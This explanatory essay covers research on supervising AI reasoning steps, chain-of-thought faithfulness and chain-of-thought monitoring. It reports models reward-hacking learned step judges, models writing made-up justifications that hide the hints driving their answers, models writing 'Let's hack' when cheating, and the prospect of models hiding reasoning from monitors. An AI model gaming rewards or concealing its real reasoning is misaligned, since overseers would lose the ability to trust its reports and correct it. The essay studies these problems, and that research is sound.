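Verifiers also made the system more reliable by identifying problems it should decline. When the system could decline the 30 percent of problems on which the process verifier was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1 to 2.7 percent. A checker that can't fix an answer can still be useful for identifying questions to leave to someone else.

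### 800,000 labelled steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, made the same comparison on MATH, a harder dataset of competition problems, and found a clear advantage for step labels. They used models fine-tuned from GPT-4. They also collected and published PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, roughly 80 times as many labels as Uesato and colleagues had.

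People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. "Neutral" covered steps that were valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading. To avoid spending money on obvious mistakes, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current verifier. In a smaller simulated test, this kind of selection made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels collected without it.

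The process verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the results, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem solved 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. The outcome verifier did only slightly better than a majority vote. The process verifier's lead grew with the number of solutions.

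They then tried all three methods on recent exams that GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training, with 100 solutions per question:

| Exam | Questions | Outcome verifier | Process verifier | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition mathematics) | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
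| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The exams are short, so the process verifier's lead over the majority vote in calculus is only three questions. But the process verifier came first on all four exams, while the outcome verifier did worse than the majority vote on the three AP exams.

#### Why the two studies disagree

The large verifiers had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with small ones. They used the large process verifier in place of human labellers and trained the small verifiers on identical solutions, changing only the labels. The verifiers trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. Those trained on final-answer labels did worst, and those trained on outcome labels from the large verifier fell in between. The large verifier could mark a solution as wrong if it reached the right answer by bad reasoning, so these lucky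 answers explain only part of the outcome verifier's disadvantage.

This test also suggests why the 2022 result was different. A small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. With more step labels, process supervision did better.

Harder problems probably widened the gap as well. Most of a model's attempts at a difficult problem contain an error, so learning that another attempt failed adds little information, whereas a step label shows where it failed. GSM8K solutions have at most about eight steps, so a verifier may not need much help to find the wrong step.

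Ought had conceded that developers could almost always get a better score by training a whole system on its results. Lightman and colleagues found an exception, where training a verifier on step labels led to more correct final answers than training it on results. But they used the verifier only to choose among finished solutions and never trained the generator to score well with it. They also graded the chosen solutions only by final answer, so their results don't show how many contained a wrong step. The earlier, smaller study is better evidence on that question.

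### Asking a model to check itself

Collecting 800,000 labels is expensive, and asking the model to check its own work would be much easier. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GSM8K. The model answered each question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with the review in its prompt. The last column shows the results when a program with the correct answers stopped the process as soon as the model got the question right.

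| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

Every model did worse after reviewing its own work. All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 problems each, so GPT-4's decline from 95.5 to 89 percent is a difference of 13 problems. But accuracy also fell with several different instructions for the review, and on a commonsense test GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one review.

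Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, some of which Huang and colleagues traced to the arrangement in the last column. There, a program stops the model whenever its answer is right, so the model can retry every wrong answer without the risk of changing a right one. The same procedure would raise the score of someone guessing on a multiple-choice test.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. In the five-step calculation, wrongly rejecting a right step did little harm, because the model started afresh and would probably be right again. On GSM8K, the model instead saw a review that might describe a mistake it hadn't made, and then tried to fix that mistake.

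Having several copies of the model debate was less accurate than taking a majority vote among the same number of separate responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other for two rounds produced nine responses in total and got 83.0 percent right, while a majority vote among nine separate responses got 88.2 percent.

None of the models in this study had been trained specifically to check their own reasoning. The results are a good reason to doubt that simply asking a 2023 model to "check your answer" worked, but later models learned to check their answers better.

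### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards for final answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the strongest evidence that a model can learn to reason without anyone supervising its steps. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero from a model that hadn't yet trained on worked demonstrations. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but didn't judge the reasoning itself.

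For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and the training procedure compared them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If a right solution contains a bad step, that step gets the same +1.73 as the rest of the solution.

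Training with this crude signal raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are numbers, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking a majority vote over its answers raised accuracy to 86.7 percent. Its solutions also became much longer, and it began to write "wait", go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. Huang and colleagues couldn't get this kind of self-correction by asking for it.

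#### Trouble with learned step judges

Guo and colleagues chose not to use a neural network to judge either answers or reasoning steps. They had found that during long training, the model learns to exploit the network's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. Retraining the network to keep up with the model takes a lot of computation.

According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, the team tried step-level judges early on and abandoned them. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, and they considered reward hacking inevitable with a learned judge.

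*Stop Summation* (2025) describes such hacking. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, the model learned to write more steps of general thinking and fewer that tried to solve anything, because only steps that tried to solve something could be wrong. With a different formula that penalised extra steps, it put its entire solution into one step, which left no separate steps to judge. In one run, rewards and accuracy dropped sharply after 365 rounds of training. The paper proposes judging a solution by its worst step instead of the sum, and adding rewards for answers that a program can verify.

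This is consistent with Lightman and colleagues' result, because their generator never learned from the verifier's scores. A verifier can be good enough to pick from a fixed set of solutions but not good enough to train against, because training searches for whatever gets a high score. The loss of accuracy beyond 400 solutions in 2021 was a mild form of the same problem. Uesato and colleagues did train against a step verifier successfully, reaching a trace error of 3.8 percent on school problems, but they trained for only a few rounds, a far shorter run than DeepSeek's.

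#### What R1 implies

R1-Zero is strong evidence against the claim that developers must supervise the steps to get good reasoning, at least where a program can check the answer. It is much weaker evidence about whether the steps are right, because the AIME score counts only answers. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek gave the final R1 an extra reward for staying in one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's accuracy, a small example of the conflict Ought had predicted between results and understandable reasoning.

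Guo and colleagues say their method needs a reliable verifier, which they don't have for tasks such as writing. For those tasks, they used human-labelled data and only a short period of reinforcement learning.

### Proofs, which have no final answer to check

Training can't reward a proof for its final answer, because the problem already states the conclusion. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), also from DeepSeek, reports that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and accepted other invalid proofs as correct. Ten months after R1, the company was therefore training a verifier to judge reasoning.

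Experts scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound but had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and then give it a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, so it would get half the full reward if it gave 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0.

Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks for correctly giving a proof 0, even if the flaw it cited didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems the verifier listed were real and justified its score. When they included the meta-verifier's judgment in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

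#### Teaching the writer to check

On its own, the proof generator tended to rate its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. Shao and colleagues therefore had it write a proof and then assess it, and rewarded both. The proof's score counted for 76 percent of the reward and the honesty and accuracy of the assessment for 24 percent. As a result, the generator received a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and the highest for fixing the flaw before assessing the proof.

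As the proofs improved, experts needed longer to find the errors. The researchers began to label new proofs automatically, by running the verifier many times and having the meta-verifier check any errors it found. If no run found a real error, the proof was labeled correct. In the last two rounds of training, these labels completely replaced human ones.

For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of proofs, checked each one 64 times and used the criticisms to write better versions. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Experts then marked the best proofs:

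| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, and partial credit for another |
| Putnam 2024 (university students) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

Repeating a check helps only to the extent that the checks miss flaws independently. If each check had a 20 percent chance of noticing a flaw and the checks were independent, the chance that all 64 would miss it is less than one in a million (0.8⁶⁴). If they all miss the same kind of flaw, 64 checks catch no more of those flaws than one does. The automatic labels carry the same risk, because the verifier would then be trained to accept the flaws it already misses. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, and the competition results suggest that shared errors had little effect,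 at least on problems of this kind.

DeepSeekMath-V2 supports a weaker version of the claim that steps need supervision. Training on proofs requires some way to judge the reasoning, because there is nothing else to reward. But the experts scored each proof as a whole and never labelled individual steps, so the method mixes outcome and process supervision. By the end, it also relied much less on people than PRM800K did.

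### Getting step labels without people

Other researchers kept the step labels but looked for cheaper ways to get them. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method that rates a step by having a model finish the solution many times from that point. In the problem about Beth's cookies, a model that has written "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" will often go on to reach the right answer, 6, but it rarely will after writing "4 + 2 = 6 dozen". The share of continuations that succeed becomes the step's label, so the method gets step labels from outcome supervision without anyone reading the steps. A label can still be wrong when the model recovers from a bad step or reaches the right answer by luck.

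Sometimes a program can check the steps. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a program rejects any proof containing a step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. *LeanPRM* uses Lean to label steps, then trains a verifier on those labels to judge proofs in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for using programmatic checks directly as rewards wherever possible, because models can game a learned judge of steps just as they can game a learned judge of answers.

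OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 includes machine-checked Lean proofs. In the five-step calculation, Lean would count as a checker that rejects 100 percent of invalid steps, so a chain that passes has none, however unreliable the model that wrote it. The model may still fail to find a proof. This is the best case for checking every step, and no person has to do the checking. It doesn't show that developers have to train models on step labels, since Lean can check a proof no matter how the model learned to write it.

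Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Lean, like the calculator in 2021, would accept 4 + 2 = 6 even though that equation is a misreading of the cookie problem. But reading one statement is far less work than reading a long proof.

Most work outside mathematics and programming has no equivalent of Lean, and learned verifiers may not be an adequate substitute. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that even in mathematics, step-level verifiers typically did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that general models prompted to criticise each step did better on these problems. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls it an open question whether process supervision that works in mathematics will help find errors in medicine, law or biology. Experts in those fields may disagree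 about whether a step is wrong, so even labelling the steps would be hard.

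## Did the written steps show how the model reached its answer?

A complete proof supports its conclusion regardless of how the model found it, but most written reasoning isn't a proof. When a model recommends a treatment or chooses between two job applicants, its reasons could all be true and still allow a different choice. If something else decided the choice, such as a remark by the user, checking those reasons can't reveal an error in how the model chose.

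A step can therefore have three separate properties:

- It is correct if it is true and follows from the earlier steps.
- It is useful to the model if writing it makes a right answer more likely.
- It is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

A model that misreads the cookie problem and writes "4 + 2 = 6 dozen" may be recording its mistake faithfully, and mistakes recorded this way are the easiest to catch. On an easy question, a model may write correct steps that it didn't need to reach the answer. A model may also write an argument for an answer because the user hinted at it, and then rely on that argument to reach the answer. In that case the argument contributes to the answer but leaves out the hint.

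### Biased prompts

Researchers can't simply read a model's reasons from its parameters, so they change something and see whether the answer changes. Turpin and colleagues (2023) changed the prompt. In one test, they made "A" the right option in every solved example, and in another, they had the user suggest an answer. If the model's answers shift toward "A" or the suggested answer, but its written steps include neither the pattern nor the suggestion, then those steps leave out part of what caused the answer.

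*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that accuracy with a chain of thought fell by 4.7 percentage points when "A" was the right answer in every example in the prompt. The drop isn't large, but a reader can't tell which answers it affected, because the models' reasoning gave other explanations and never mentioned the pattern. Turpin and colleagues also found models justifying answers that were biased against certain demographic groups, again without mentioning the bias.

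### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's written reasoning instead of the prompt. Most of the researchers worked at the AI company Anthropic. They gave eight multiple-choice tests to a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned as an assistant. It typically wrote about four sentences before answering.

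In one experiment, researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for its answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30 percent of a population owned a television, and 24 percent of those owned at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2 percent. With 24 changed to 20, it got 6 percent, which wasn't among the answer options, and chose 4.67 percent.

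The last two columns of this table show how much the answers depended on the reasoning. A score of 0 would mean that the change never affected the answer.

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
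| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra, but less than 10 percent of the time on ARC Easy and two other sets of science questions. The model's answers to the science questions were therefore usually fixed before it wrote anything, and checking the steps would reveal little about why it gave them.

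A model's answers can depend on the written steps without becoming more accurate. On logic questions, the steps changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag they lowered it.

#### Two other explanations

Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether extra tokens helped just by giving the model more computation. They found no gain in accuracy, as Wei and colleagues had with an earlier model. They also tested whether the model was hiding information in its choice of words, in a code that people can't read, by having another model reword the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the useful information probably wasn't in the particular wording.

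#### Larger models relied on the steps less

On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, larger models again depended less on their written steps, and every model depended less on them when the sums were easier.

This makes sense if a model relies on written steps mainly when it can't solve the problem without them. It also means improving a model can make its explanations less informative, at least on problems of the same difficulty. Lanham and colleagues suggest choosing a less capable model when a faithful explanation matters, but few users would accept worse answers to get one.

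Lanham and colleagues had no separate way to find out how the model reached its answers, so these tests are indirect, as they acknowledge. The model's written reasons could be accurate even if its answer was settled early. And if the model corrects a planted mistake, its answer stays the same, so the test counts this as ignoring the reasoning.

### Subquestions in separate calls

If a user's hint can influence every step of a chain of thought, one remedy is to hide the hint while the model works out the steps. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this on an assistant model with the same base as Claude 1.3. They compared three ways of writing out the reasoning:

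- In an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one call.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them, still in one call.
- In factored decomposition, it writes subquestions, and separate calls answer them without seeing the original question.

One question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In factored decomposition, the model answers when The Shins formed (1996) in one call and when Paramore formed (2004) in another. If a later subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model copies that answer into the subquestion before sending it to a new call. The final call includes the original question again, along with all the subquestions and their answers.

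Answering each subquestion in a separate call could help in two ways. The call to find when The Shins formed doesn't include a user's remark that the answer is probably "no", so the remark can't influence that step. The connection between steps is also easier to see, because a later subquestion often contains an earlier answer word for word.

#### Accuracy against faithfulness

The researchers asked 1,200 questions, 300 from each of four sets, and gave the model 14 solved examples. They repeated the two main tests from Lanham and colleagues and tested both biases from Turpin and colleagues. The suggested answer was always wrong.

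| Measure | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one call | Subquestions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Effect of cutting the reasoning (higher means more reliance) | not applicable | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | not applicable | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests an answer | −16.6 points | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
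| Change in accuracy when "A" is right in every example | −7.1 points | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

Splitting a question across separate calls to the model gave the most faithful reasoning on every test, but it raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, compared with 6.3 for a chain of thought. The gap was similar on the questions best suited to splitting, those in HotpotQA, where a typical question asks whether two bands had the same number of members. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 87.3 percent with a chain of thought and 83.0 percent with separate calls.

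Writing subquestions in a single call was enough to make the model much more sensitive to planted mistakes, but the user's suggestion still lowered its accuracy by 29.1 points, more than with any other method in the table. Only answering the subquestions in isolation reduced that effect. An ordinary chain of thought also made the model easier to sway than direct answering did, perhaps because the model could use the reasoning to justify the user's answer.

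The results for "A" are much less informative. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the 2.1-point gain to noise, so differences of a point or two between the other methods could also be noise. They also used different questions and prompts from Turpin and colleagues, so the 1.2-point drop here doesn't contradict the earlier 4.7-point drop.

#### What isolation left open

With separate calls, performance still fell 9.2 points when the user suggested an answer. Both the call that writes the subquestions and the call that gives the final answer include the suggestion. Sometimes the subanswers supported more than one option and the model chose between them without explaining why, so the written reasoning left out the step that decided the answer.

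Answering subquestions in isolation also caused some of the lost accuracy. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, then repeated them and still got no answer. Ought's judges had a similar problem with the film reviews. Hiding the context removes the user's bias but can also remove facts that a worker needs.

Sensitivity to mistakes also has a drawback. If a planted mistake changes a third of the answers, the model's own mistakes will probably affect many answers. That is acceptable if someone checks the steps, because they can find the mistakes that change answers. Without a checker, a model that ignores a bad step may be more accurate.

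The study tested one model on four sets of questions, so the size of the trade-off may differ for other models or questions. But it showed a benefit of decomposition that accuracy scores alone would not have revealed.

### Hints and reasoning models

Reasoning models learn to use their written steps, so it seemed plausible that those steps would be more faithful. In April 2025, Anthropic tested this on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek's R1 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Some were remarks such as "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]", while others put the answer in what looked like the question's metadata.

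When the hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average and R1 39 percent. For hints that described the answer as coming from unauthorised access to a system, Claude's rate was 41 percent and R1's was 19 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

Anthropic then trained a version of Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the final results, to see whether relying more on reasoning would make its reasoning more faithful. The rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first but levelled off at 28 percent on MMLU questions and 20 percent on GPQA, a harder science test.

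In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched hints. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the test settings their written steps mentioned using the hints less than 2 percent of the time. The steps often gave made-up reasons instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a model is asked which of four things increases cancer risk, sees a hint that the answer is fish, and writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

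Anthropic acknowledges that the models could answer all of these questions without reasoning in writing. Harder questions might require written reasoning, but in this study models mentioned the hints less often on harder questions. That result is inconclusive, because a hint makes even a very hard multiple-choice question easy to answer.

#### What counts as admitting a hint

Written steps that leave out a hint may still have helped produce the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which a hint slightly biases many steps and the effect builds up without the hint ever being mentioned. The steps would then be an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) summarises a supporting study by Zaman and Srivastava. For some models, more than half of the explanations that the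 hint test had classified as unfaithful counted as faithful under other measures.

It also matters whether people read the model's reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint led one of 12 reasoning models with published parameters to a wrong answer. In 11.8 percent of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in neither its reasoning nor its final answer. But someone who read only the final answer would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of them.

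That result is much better than Anthropic's, but the models, hints and case selection all differed, so the comparison isn't good evidence of progress over time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an even wider gap for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, which mentioned hints in 93 percent of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. Those figures come from a keyword search, which can't distinguish a model that relied on a hint from one that only mentioned it.

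### When a model has to write its reasoning down

An incomplete account of a model's reasoning can still help someone catch the model doing something wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by more than 40 researchers from companies, universities and government, makes this case. It proposes automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Models that cheat on a task have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning, which is a good reason to investigate even if the rest of the text is unreliable.

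Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why misbehaviour might show up in the text. A model may need to write its reasoning down because the task takes more consecutive steps than one forward pass allows, or it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to. The need is a safer basis for monitoring than the tendency, because training could remove the tendency, or the model could suppress it if it detects that its text is being monitored.

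This distinction helps explain the earlier results. Lanham and colleagues' model relied most on its written reasoning in algebra, where it got only 28 percent of questions right without that reasoning. The hint tests mostly measure tendency, since a model can copy a hinted answer in one pass, so they are a poor guide to what a monitor would see if a model were planning a long cyberattack.

Even when a model must write out its reasoning to solve a task, the text is only guaranteed to contain some of the information the model uses. People may not be able to understand that information, and it may not include the incriminating part. Some harmful actions also need little reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes measuring how legible the reasoning is and how much of it the text covers, rather than trying to establish full faithfulness.

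#### A problem for process supervision

Korbak and colleagues warn that training could make the written reasoning less informative. If developers reward only final answers, the steps may drift away from readable English, although there is no direct pressure on them to look good. Rewarding the steps themselves may teach a model to write steps that score well, regardless of how it reached its answer.

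Training a model on its reasoning steps could make them more correct but less faithful to how it reaches its answers, which complicates Ought's case for process supervision. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure this effect, but they don't reject such training, since it might also lead models to reason in safer ways. Lightman and colleagues used a verifier only to choose among finished solutions, which avoids much of the pressure that training puts on the written steps.

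New architectures could also make written steps unnecessary. Some experimental models carry intermediate results forward as lists of numbers instead of words, which would leave a monitor with little to read.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. Developers may be able to counteract this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor's verdict as the reward. This training made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

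### Are the traces reasoning at all?

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop calling a model's written steps "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that the steps improve answers, but say this is not necessarily because of what the steps mean.

The researchers' best evidence comes from small models that learned to find paths through mazes. A\*, a standard search algorithm, solved each maze and recorded which squares it examined. The models trained on the maze, this record and the path, so a program could check whether the records they later wrote were valid. Whether a record was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. The researchers then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so each record described the wrong maze. Accuracy was high whether all the records were correct or all were swapped, and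 it dipped only when the training data mixed the two.

The maze experiments show that steps can help a model even when they are incorrect. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the extra text works like an addition to the prompt that makes the right answer more likely, and that it needn't make sense to people.

Kambhampati and colleagues also report a risk in relying on people to check steps. In one of their studies, participants saw answers they couldn't verify themselves, either alone, with the model's reasoning, or with a summary of that reasoning. The reasoning made them more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers conclude that trust should come from verifying the solution itself. That works for a maze or a proof, but not for Christiano and colleagues' transit system.

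The maze result is hard to extend to all written reasoning. Those models learned one narrow task from artificial records, while a large language model has learned from a great deal of text in which steps lead to conclusions. In Lanham and colleagues' algebra problems, changing the content of a step often changed the answer. It is also hard to see how a reasoning model could keep a correct running total through hundreds of additions without using the totals it writes.

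#### Dots and unnecessary steps

Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 New York University study that also supports the critics. It found that strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of thought. Dots did not do this in the tests by Wei, Lanham and their colleagues, whose models had never learned to use them that way. William Merrill, who worked on the New York University study, says nothing guarantees that a chain of thought "has to be meaningful in any sense".

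Another study found that 30 to 60 percent of the steps written by some reasoning models had very little effect on their answers to math questions. Removing half the steps hardly lowered the scores. A checker could therefore spend a lot of time on steps that barely affected the answer. Some of those steps may still be meaningful, since rechecking a correct result wouldn't change the answer either.

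Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed some of the critical research from 2025, saying that its results came from a quirk in models that are now obsolete. He told Quanta that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would", and that anyone could look at the chain of thought behind its solution to a famous mathematical problem. But OpenAI had published only a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

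OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw reasoning of their models, only summaries of it. Outside researchers can check whether the mathematics in a summary is correct, but they can't use the summary to test whether the model relied on the steps it shows.
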